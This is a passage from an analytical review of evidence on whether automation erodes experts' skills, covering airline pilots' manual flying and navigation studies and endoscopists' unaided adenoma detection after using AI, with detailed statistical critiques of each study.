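The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20.0 per cent of the time when the autopilot was flying, 11.7 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 per cent when they flew by hand on raw data. The figure was also 20 per cent when the flight management computer was navigating, but fell to 5 per cent when the pilots navigated themselves. Casner and colleagues find this ironic because one stated purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight.

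Mind-wandering was not significantly related to errors in hand flying. But pilots who reported more of it made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (r = .76). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation among pilots associated with mind-wandering, about 31 per cent for navigation errors and 58 per cent for stall warnings.

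Both figures are very uncertain with so few pilots. A standard way to find a 95 per cent interval is to convert r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3), or 0.277 for 16 pilots. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives these ranges:

| Mind-wandering compared with | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation errors | .56 | .09 to .83 |
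| Stall warnings | .76 | .42 to .91 |

The link with navigation errors could be anywhere from near zero to very strong. The link with stall warnings looks firmer, but the calculation assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which the warnings did not have. A few pilots with ten or more warnings could account for much of the correlation. Casner and colleagues also report such a link for only one of the three failures, and the strongest of several results tends to exaggerate the true effect.

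The correlations fit the team's view that pilots who "set it and forget it" lose the skill, but they also fit the simpler explanation that pilots whose minds drifted that day missed things as a result. The researchers measured mind-wandering only during the experiment, so they could not tell whether a pilot had been doing it for years.

### How far the evidence supports skill decay

The argument from these results to skill decay runs roughly as follows:

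1. The pilots had once mastered both hand flying and the cognitive skills.
2. They had since had little practice at either without automation.
3. They now do the first well and the second badly.

Conclusion: when automation takes over, cognitive skills fade more than manual ones.

The first premise rests on the pilots' memories of their early training, which for many was long ago. Pilots who were trained may also never have become skilled. Three of the 16 did not report considerable training in puzzling instrument readings, so for them a poor diagnosis may not show a loss of skill.

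The second premise is only partly true. Eleven pilots still sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none had comparable practice at beacon navigation. Manual skill may have lasted better partly because the pilots used it more. The researchers also couldn't learn much about the effect of practice, because only two pilots practised on raw data and none with beacons.

The third premise has the most serious problem, because Casner and colleagues did not match the two kinds of task for difficulty. Finding the missed approach point at a strange airport without a map may be harder than holding a speed, and airline pilots in 1975 might have made some of the same mistakes. A comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated by beacon, or earlier scores for the same pilots, would have helped settle this. The study had neither, so strictly speaking it measured unaided skill on one day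 rather than a decline.

Some of the study's evidence still suggests that the pilots' skills had decayed. The same pilots took both sets of tests, so a lack of general ability or motivation would not easily explain why they did well on one and badly on the other. The pattern also matches the 1971 experiment on pilots who had stopped flying. Several errors, such as failing to fly a heading printed on the chart, are hard to attribute to the difficulty of the task.

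The study is therefore good evidence that experienced pilots can be weak at navigating and diagnosing failures alone. It is moderate evidence that they used to be better, and it cannot show how fast they got worse.

### Hand flying slips without recent practice

For the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave 66 airline pilots a difficult test of hand flying in a Boeing 737 simulator. They flew in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Low cloud then forced every pilot into a missed approach. An examiner rated the handling skills of 78 per cent as desirable and those of the other 22 per cent as tolerable but noticeably weaker. None of the 66 had failed the licence check they took just beforehand, so even the weaker pilots were legally fit to fly.

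Seventy-seven per cent of the pilots thought that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened their flying ability. Ebbatson estimated recent practice from the number of long hand-flown approaches each pilot had made in the past month, which ranged from none to ten. Recent practice had a significant influence on performance, greater than that of the hours a pilot had built up over a career in less automated aircraft. It particularly affected speed control, which the pilots in the 747 study also struggled with during the missed approach.

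However, the pilots chose how often to fly by hand. Those who are good at it may enjoy it and do it more, in which case their skill would partly explain how much they practice. A study of pilots whose schedules give them different amounts of practice partly avoids this problem.

Haslbeck and Hoermann carried out such a study, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), with 126 randomly selected pilots. Short-haul pilots land several times as often as long-haul pilots, whatever they would prefer. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the details of the four groups:

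| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 3.5 |

In one study, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to fly the approach to Munich on raw data through low cloud and gusty wind. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew short or long haul predicted performance better than any other factor measured, including total flying hours and time since flight school. Each fleet included both captains and first officers, so rank alone cannot explain the difference.

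The main weakness is that the two fleets fly different aircraft. Short-haul pilots took the test in an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots in a simulator of the much heavier A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, so pilots should be able to fly both with similar precision. This makes it unlikely that the aircraft explain the whole difference, but does not rule it out.

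In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The pilots were apparently drawn from the same project, so this is not independent evidence. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits for keeping a licence. An exact test on those counts alone gives a p-value of about .07, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The captains' average deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers', which leaves less room for doubt.

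This comparison isolates the effect of practice less well than the one with four groups. The captains were 20 years older on average, so age could also explain their poorer flying. Their last two simulator sessions had also concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying, but that is itself a difference in practice.

Some of the gap may reflect pilots' flying strategies. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar distinguish pilots who keep correcting small deviations from those who accept a steady offset and save effort. The researchers asked everyone to fly as accurately as possible, but when following the descent beam, 77.8 per cent of short-haul pilots made continual corrections, compared with 56.7 per cent of long-haul pilots. The researchers think pilots adopt these strategies with little conscious control but can switch when a situation demands it. A long-haul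 pilot might therefore fly more accurately in an emergency than in this test.

Two smaller studies had similar results. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006), in *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, tested 110 airline, corporate and military pilots in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Those more inclined to use automated modes were worse at cross-checking their instruments and at manual flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found that their flying fell below the standard for an airline transport licence.

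These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they appear to. In the 747 study, a pilot was off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. In the Airbus study, the limit was one dot, a mark partway along the scale, so the same path could break the licence limit there and contain no error in the 747 study. Casner and colleagues were also asking whether pilots could fly acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann were asking whether some flew less accurately than others, and a skill can decline measurably but still be good enough.

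Manual skill seems to erode when pilots haven't practised recently. Most pilots remain competent, though about a quarter of the long-haul captains were outside their licence limits on a demanding approach. Ebbatson and the Airbus researchers mainly scored how well pilots controlled the aircraft, so their results don't show whether navigation and diagnosis would have declined more.

### A randomised test of a cognitive skill

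Unlike the pilot studies, a 2020 flight-planning experiment used random assignment. Students with no flying experience learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule that pilots use. They had to get everything right on a practice test before starting, then completed five sessions, two weeks apart.

All the students used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept using it by hand, another used an automated version every time, and a third alternated between the two. The researchers analysed the 46 students who finished, out of 59 who began.

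| Group | Students | Correct answers, first session | Correct answers, last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Automated between the two tests | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The automation group lost 40 percentage points and the manual group lost 20, a difference that was just significant (p = .045). The alternating group's loss fell between these and did not differ significantly from either. The automation group also found the last session more demanding than the first.

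The experiment is direct evidence that using an automated tool does not give people the practice they get from doing the calculation themselves. It does not show that the tool itself did harm, because there was no group that stayed away for eight weeks, and such a group might have done just as badly.

The students were also very unlike airline pilots because they had only just learned the skill. Even those who practised by hand got worse, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong. Their steep losses are therefore weak evidence of how quickly someone with thousands of hours of experience would forget. But the result supports the idea that watching a machine calculate is a poor substitute for calculating. The decay argument depends on this idea, which had to be assumed in the 747 study.

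### Claims from 2025

A recent attempt to put a rate on pilots' forgetting shows how easily a small study can acquire more precision than it had. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes a training programme and uses a simple model to decide how often pilots need to practise:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R is the level of skill, t the time without practice and λ the rate of forgetting. To set the rate for cognitive skills, he uses a decline of about 30 per cent over four months, a finding he attributes to Casner and colleagues. At that rate, a pilot's cognitive skills would fall below the 80 per cent threshold after about two and a half months.

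Casner and his team did not report a rate of forgetting for working pilots. They tested each pilot only once, and calculating a rate would require testing the same people more than once. The four-month gap comes from the 1971 experiment, which they describe in their introduction.

Leonidov also counts 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of a commercial jet in flight. He says reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. A crew that recognises a problem late may still fly well by hand, so the total of 41 does not show which kind of skill was missing.

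Data from ordinary flights may eventually help show which skills fade. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports an analysis at one large airline in which 30 per cent of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This suggests rough handling, but the airline would need figures from earlier years, or from pilots who fly by hand more often, to show a decline.

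### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 is the accident people most often bring up in this debate. In June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar cite the French investigators' final report, published in 2012, as one of several accident reports that they say revealed inadequate manual flying due to a lack of recent practice and training.

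The accident shows how much can depend on what a crew does after the automation stops, but it is much weaker evidence about why a crew does the wrong thing. Suppose a pilot raises the nose of an aircraft that is close to a stall, when the remedy is to lower it. The pilot may have lost the feel for controlling the aircraft by hand, or may still have it but believe a false reading or not realise that a stall is near. A pilot with both manual skill and the ability to read the situation may also be too startled to use them. Flight recorders capture the same control movement in every case.

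Casner and colleagues could partly separate these possibilities because they scored diagnosis and control separately and had also watched the same pilots fly with working instruments. Fifteen of the 16 pilots worked out that the airspeed readings were false, but all except one of the 16 still came close to a stall. Investigators can't run those checks on a crew after a crash. To blame lost skill with any confidence, they would need to know how well the same pilots flew by hand before they came to rely on automation, and how pilots with more recent practice would have handled the same failure.

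Accidents are also a biased sample. A list of crashes leaves out crews who lose their airspeed readings and handle the problem, so it cannot show how often pilots still have the skill they need.

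## Whether endoscopists detect less without AI after working with it

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Endoscopists are easier to follow over time because clinics keep a record of every colonoscopy. Researchers can use these records to compare how often doctors find adenomas without AI before and after clinics introduce it. A team in Poland found that unaided detection fell by about a fifth within months, while teams in Japan and Norway found no fall.

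### The Polish study

A study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, used records from four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. The centres installed an Olympus CADe system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, whether a doctor had AI depended on the date of the examination, because the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

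ACCEPT was a trial of screening, but the switch also affected patients who came for other reasons, such as symptoms or a check-up after earlier polyps. Budzyń and colleagues studied these diagnostic patients, comparing unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was installed with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

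Nineteen endoscopists, 16 physicians and three surgeons, performed the examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, apparently counted from medical school.

| | Before AI | After AI, system off | After AI, system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

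Unaided ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 (p = .0089). At the old rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about

648 × 0.284 = 184

of the later unaided patients, which is 39 more than the 145 in whom they did find one. The interval puts the shortfall anywhere between about 10 patients and 68.

After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of patients in whom an adenoma was found divided by the number in whom none was found, so the old odds were 226 ÷ 569, or 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.27, or an ADR of about 21.5 per cent. The adjustment made the estimated fall slightly larger.

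Patients in the last two columns should have been much alike because dates were randomly assigned to have AI or not. Deskilling is tested by comparing the first two columns, and the random schedule didn't make those groups alike. Those patients came at different times of year, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have affected the result.

The doctors' exposure to AI was also fairly small. They averaged about 39 examinations each with the system on (734 in total), not counting any in the excluded first hundreds or in screening. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and his colleague Marcin Romańczyk said they had expected a small effect at most. They thought a drop across several centres and most of the endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior".

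### Where the fall happened

The paper gives each centre's count before AI and its total for the whole study. Subtracting one from the other gives the count afterwards.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, system off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
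| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell at every centre, but the fall at Centre 2 was equivalent to finding adenomas in about one fewer patient. ADR fell most at the two centres where it had been highest.

The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5 per cent before AI to 22.4 per cent after it. The 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The women account for about 26 of the 39 missing patients, although they did only slightly more than a quarter of the later unaided examinations. Five doctors are too few to support any conclusion about women, but the overall result depends heavily on this small group, whose ADR started high.

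Three of the paper's subgroup intervals look misprinted:

- For surgeons, the paper gives a change of −8.3 points with an interval of −18.9 to −2.4. The counts give an upper limit of +2.4, so the fall was not significant.
- For Centre 3, the paper gives −21.4 to 2.8. The counts give −21.4 to −2.8, so this fall was significant.
- For male patients aged 60 and over, the paper gives a change of 1.6 with an interval of −9.8 to 3.0, which is lopsided. An upper limit of 13.0 would fit. If the 1.6 is right, detection did not fall at all in this group.

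The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* wrongly claims that the decline in detection in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All the endoscopists in the study were highly experienced.

### Other possible causes

Osmani's objection about workload is based on the rise in colonoscopies from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. This weakens Osmani's objection, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations. If the extra diagnostic examinations replaced screening ones, the doctors may have been no busier than before.

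The baseline counts give another reason to doubt the doubling. Four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations, which is surprisingly even for three months of ordinary work. The paper does not mention a quota, but if the researchers stopped at about 200 per centre, the doubling would be partly an effect of how they collected the records. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, criticises the paper for not describing in detail how the researchers selected patients.

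The suspension of screening makes a change in the patients more plausible, since people from a waiting list may differ from those who would have come anyway. Some differences are known. The share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 per cent, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. The doctors found adenomas in 30.2 per cent of men and 22.6 per cent of women, so the extra men should have raised ADR by about half a point. Age works the other way, because ADR was 35.6 per cent in patients aged 60 and over but only 14.8 per cent in younger ones. To explain the whole six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by

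6.0 ÷ (35.6 − 14.8) = 0.29

or 29 percentage points. A three-year change in the median age suggests nothing like that.

The researchers similarly point out that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell even though the later group had more men and more sedation, both of which usually raise it. The point about men is sound, but in their data ADR was about the same with sedation (25.9 per cent) as without it (25.1 per cent).

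Unrecorded differences between the patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 per cent of patients, and for another 32 per cent it was recorded only as "other", a category that included changes in bowel habit. ADR fell in all five categories of reason, though no fall was statistically significant on its own. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains, meaning that unmeasured differences between the patients still distort the comparison.

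Regression to the mean is the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A centre that happens to see many patients with adenomas in one season will probably see fewer in the next, even if its doctors work just as well. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started high. It is a weaker explanation for the average fall, because nothing suggests that the researchers chose the four centres for having high detection rates that autumn. The centres could still have had high rates by chance, but the p-value already accounts for much of that chance variation.

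The records also lacked withdrawal times, which Budzyń and colleagues list as a limitation. Endoscopists do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and those who hurry find less. Shorter withdrawals might mean that detection fell because of time pressure or impatience, whereas unchanged times would suggest that the doctors were searching less effectively.

Finally, the review *Augmentation or erosion* lists general trends and seasonal variation among the possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the periods short, and that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. But the second point also supports Osmani's doubt that AI could erode such doctors' skill in three months.

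The study had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI during the same months. Such a group would have helped with most of these problems. If its ADR had also fallen that winter, AI would be an unlikely cause.

### Results that fit poorly with lost skill

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, which are the larger or more abnormal ones, after AI as before it (0.063 per colonoscopy versus 0.062). Total adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .071). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

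The counts of all adenomas and of advanced adenomas are weak evidence that doctors' skill was intact. The count of all adenomas fell by 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as ADR, and the fall was not statistically significant because such counts vary a lot between patients. Advanced adenomas were rare, with about 49 found before AI was introduced and 41 after. If doctors had begun to miss a fifth of them, the number found per colonoscopy would have dropped by only 0.013, well within the study's margin of error of 0.03. Doctors who search less carefully may also miss small growths before they miss larger ones. The result for advanced adenomas is still mildly reassuring for patients.

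Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 before working with AI and 1.92 afterward. If they had become worse at spotting adenomas, this average should have fallen along with the ADR, because a less observant doctor will usually still find one adenoma in a patient who has four, but will find fewer of the four. A steady average with a lower ADR would be expected if fewer of the later patients had adenomas. However, this is only weak evidence of a change in patients, since the margin of error is about a third of an adenoma either way.

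The ADR with AI on fits the deskilling account less well. At 25.3 per cent, it was above the unaided rate that winter but below the unaided rate of 28.4 per cent from before AI. If AI adds several points and nothing else had changed, the rate on AI days should have been above 28.4 per cent. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully both with and without AI, with the system making up only part of the loss. The difference between AI days and the period before AI could also be due to chance, since it was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02).

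Whatever the cause, overall detection at the Polish clinics did not improve after they introduced AI. ADR was 24.0 per cent across all 1,382 later examinations, with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker comments that the paper indicates AI still spots more cancers overall. This is misleading because the study measured mainly adenomas, and AI-assisted examinations did better only than unaided ones from the same winter. That difference was 2.9 points, with an interval of roughly −1.5 to 7.5, which includes zero.

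### Whether trials exaggerate the benefit of AI

Budzyń and colleagues also use these figures to suggest that unusually poor results in the groups without AI may explain part of the ADR gap between groups with and without CADe in randomised trials. They cite a pooled analysis of 20 such trials in which CADe raised ADR by 8.1 percentage points. Zhou cites a later analysis of 44 trials and more than 36,000 patients, in which ADR was 44.7 per cent with CADe and 36.7 per cent without.

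Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A trial measures the benefit of AI by comparing patients examined with it and patients examined without it.
2. If the same doctors examine both groups, they are using AI regularly while they do the unaided examinations.
3. Regular use of AI lowers unaided detection.

Conclusion: the unaided group does worse than it would in a clinic without AI, so the trial exaggerates the benefit.

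In Poland, AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided work in the same months, but to lower it by 3.1 points compared with unaided work before AI was introduced. If unaided detection in the pooled trials had also dropped by six points, the true benefit of AI would be about two points instead of eight.

The third premise is the claim in dispute, so the argument cannot support the Polish finding. The second premise is true of some trials but may not be true of others. Zhou replies that judging the claim requires checking, for each trial, whether the doctors doing unaided examinations had been exposed to AI. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers repeat the idea but say their study could only suggest it.

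Existing trial data could test whether exposure to AI lowers unaided detection. If it does, ADR in the unaided group should start near the doctors' usual level and fall during the trial. Trials that assign whole clinics to work with or without AI would avoid this problem, because doctors in the unaided clinics would not be using AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a large trial that randomised groups instead of individual patients and still found a benefit. This is some evidence against the Polish suggestion, provided the groups kept exposed and unexposed doctors apart.

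In a recent trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, highly experienced endoscopists working without AI had a higher adenoma detection rate than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, which gives no sign that their unaided detection had fallen. AI produced no detectable improvement. The doctors may have searched harder because they knew they were in a trial, which would hide any effect of exposure to AI.

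Other studies suggest that skilled doctors gain little from AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that ADR with AI was no worse than without it but not significantly better. The additional adenomas were mostly tiny. Zhou reports that in a three-month trial at her institution, Stanford, ADR was 40.1 per cent with CADe and 41.8 per cent without it, and that the unit did not keep the system.

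A smaller benefit is less likely to outweigh any loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap* reports that, while in use, AI also leads doctors to remove about 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that were never going to become cancer, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancer or deaths.

### Three years in Japan

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed unaided detection for much longer than the Polish team did. The study ran at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital put CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it, so the doctors kept doing both kinds of examination. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

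The researchers enrolled 5,717 of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy. They then used propensity score matching, which pairs patients who have similar characteristics but received different treatment. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, lists the characteristics as age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation. Matching left 2,356 patients in each group.

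ADR was 8.1 points higher with CADe (40.5 per cent) than without it (32.4 per cent). These are averages over three years, so they cannot show whether unaided detection changed. To examine that, the researchers divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR was at least 25 per cent before CADe was introduced, and low detectors. They plotted each group's unaided results on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

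A CUSUM chart keeps a running score of how far someone's results depart from a standard. A simple version is

S = (x₁ − p) + (x₂ − p) + … + (xₙ − p)

where x is 1 if the doctor finds no adenoma in an examination and 0 if the doctor finds one, and p is the share of examinations without a find that counts as acceptable. With an acceptable ADR of 25 per cent, p is 0.75. Each examination without a find adds 0.25 to the score and each find subtracts 0.75. A doctor with an ADR of 32 per cent would see the score fall by 3.5 over 50 examinations, while a doctor exactly at the standard would see it stay level.

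In unaided examinations, the high detectors' line fell below the lower limit, which indicates acceptable performance, while the low detectors' line stayed between that limit and the one for unacceptable performance. Okumura and colleagues concluded that both groups had maintained their unaided detection and that the high detectors had learned faster.

The evidence for learning is weaker than it sounds, because on a chart with a fixed standard the line keeps falling for anyone who beats the standard, whether or not they are improving. If a doctor's ADR slipped from 40 to 35 per cent against a standard of 25 per cent, the line would still fall, but by 5 every 50 examinations instead of 7.5. The high detectors had been chosen for beating 25 per cent. If the study used a standard near that level, their chart would be good evidence that they stayed above it but not that they improved, and a modest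 decline could go unnoticed.

The studies also cover different periods. Budzyń and colleagues compared detection just before AI was introduced with detection just after, whereas the Japanese charts track detection once CADe was in place. An early drop followed by three steady years might look like no decline in those charts. There was also little information about any one doctor, since the 53 doctors averaged 44 unaided examinations each over the whole study (2,356 in total).

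The two groups of patients may not have been as similar as the matching suggests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East noted that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without CADe. The Japanese researchers replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres, too large for AI to make much difference to finding them. They think it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching had missed. If the patients in the rooms without CADe were at higher risk, the unaided ADR would overstate how well the doctors searched.

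The figures in the reply are inconsistent. It reports 31 invasive cancers without CADe and 16 with it, or 1.8 and 0.7 per cent, but 31 out of 2,356 is 1.3 per cent. It also reports 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas, or 4.6 and 3.0 per cent, but 79 out of 2,356 is 3.4 per cent. If the counts are correct, the difference in high-grade adenomas could be due to chance, and the evidence for a difference in cancers is weaker than reported, with a p-value of about .03 instead of .001.

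The Japanese study therefore makes a large, continuing decline unlikely at that hospital, but it does not rule out a small decline or one that happened early.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. All of them worked first without AI-based computer-aided detection (CADe), then with it, and then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

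The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, instead of the adenoma detection rate. The Norwegian quality registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
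| Less experienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Experienced doctors found about as much in every phase, with or without CADe. The less experienced doctors found more while they had CADe. Afterwards their rate still looked higher than at the start, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between doctors was almost exactly 1. The apparent improvement mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25, and doctors who had found more from the start did most of the rest.

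Pedersen and colleagues also classify individual doctors. They label three of the experienced doctors deskilled and three upskilled, and three of the less experienced doctors deskilled, two upskilled and two unchanged. These labels go further than the data allow. One supposedly deskilled doctor went from 22 finds in 96 examinations to 3 in 17, and a single extra find would have erased the decline. Chance alone would produce a similar mixture of rises and falls even if nobody's skill had changed.

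For experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval, 0.76, is above the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland looks unlikely. A loss of two or three percentage points remains possible. These doctors also had more exposure to AI than those in Poland. They averaged 181 examinations each in the CADe phase, all meant to be done with the system on, compared with about 39 recorded AI examinations per doctor in the Polish study.

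The trial provides weaker evidence about the less experienced doctors. They were still learning, and their average examination in the last phase came about 17 months later than in the first. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some damage from CADe. The trial had no group that went without CADe throughout, so it cannot separate the effect of CADe from that improvement. These doctors also saw fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease and more patients with symptoms in the last phase.

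### Why the results might differ

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Records from before and after AI, 4 centres | Prospective, matched patients, 1 hospital | Prospective, three phases in fixed order, 3 clinics |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Exposure to AI | About 3 months, on some days | 3 years, in half the rooms | One phase of continuous use |
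| Unaided work measured | While AI was in use on other days | While AI was in use in other rooms | After AI had gone |
| Outcome | ADR | ADR, followed by CUSUM | Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over time | No significant change |

None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Yuichi Mori co-authored the Polish and Norwegian papers and the conference abstract on the Japanese study, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups.

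Pedersen and colleagues suggest timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On average, the experienced Norwegians' examinations in the last phase came about four months after those in the CADe phase. If a habit of searching less thoroughly had worn off by then, both results could be right, and the effect would be temporary. But the Japanese doctors were also switching between aided and unaided work, and their detection did not decline, so timing cannot easily explain all three results.

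The results may also depend on which growths each study counted. The Polish data showed no fall in detection of advanced adenomas, so the drop may have been mostly in small ones. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show a failure to find them. A decline limited mostly to small growths would matter less to patients than the Polish headline result suggests, because small growths are less likely to be dangerous.

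Part of the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the unadjusted Polish odds ratio, 0.70, with the Norwegian one for experienced doctors, 0.93, gives a p-value of about .08. By the usual standard, that difference is not statistically significant, although the two studies measured different things. A true loss of three or four percentage points would be within both studies' margins of error.

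Together, the studies make it unlikely that a few months with CADe leaves experienced endoscopists with a large, lasting loss of skill. A smaller loss, or one that lasts only while the doctor is using AI, is still possible. The fall in detection in the Polish study is too large to dismiss as noise, but a change in patients could explain it as easily as a change in doctors.

### Later studies, and a better test

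Few later studies address the question directly. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, compared seven Australian endoscopists' results in the six months before and after CADe was introduced. Among four who came to use it for most but not all of their examinations, the adenoma detection rate rose from 29.0 to 41.9 per cent. Among two who used it every time, the rate went from 64.2 to 58.1 per cent, which was not a significant change. The figures for the group of four combine aided and unaided examinations, so the overall rise could hide a fall in unaided detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied doctors who trained with CADe, so their results are more relevant to how doctors acquire the skill than to whether they keep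 it.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. These would be useful if they compared the unaided work of doctors who had already used AI with that of doctors who had not yet used it, over the same months. Season, suspended screening programmes and general trends would then affect both groups alike. Recording withdrawal times would help to explain any difference between the groups.

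Such a trial would need to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in ADR from p₁ to p₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

unaided examinations. A fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent requires about 820 per group, but a fall half that size requires about 3,400. The true numbers would be higher, because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other and so 100 examinations by the same person provide less information than 100 by different people. The Polish study had 795 unaided examinations before AI and 648 after it. That is somewhat too few even for a fall of the size it reported, and it would probably have missed one half as large.

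## Whether the decline is lost skill or lowered attention
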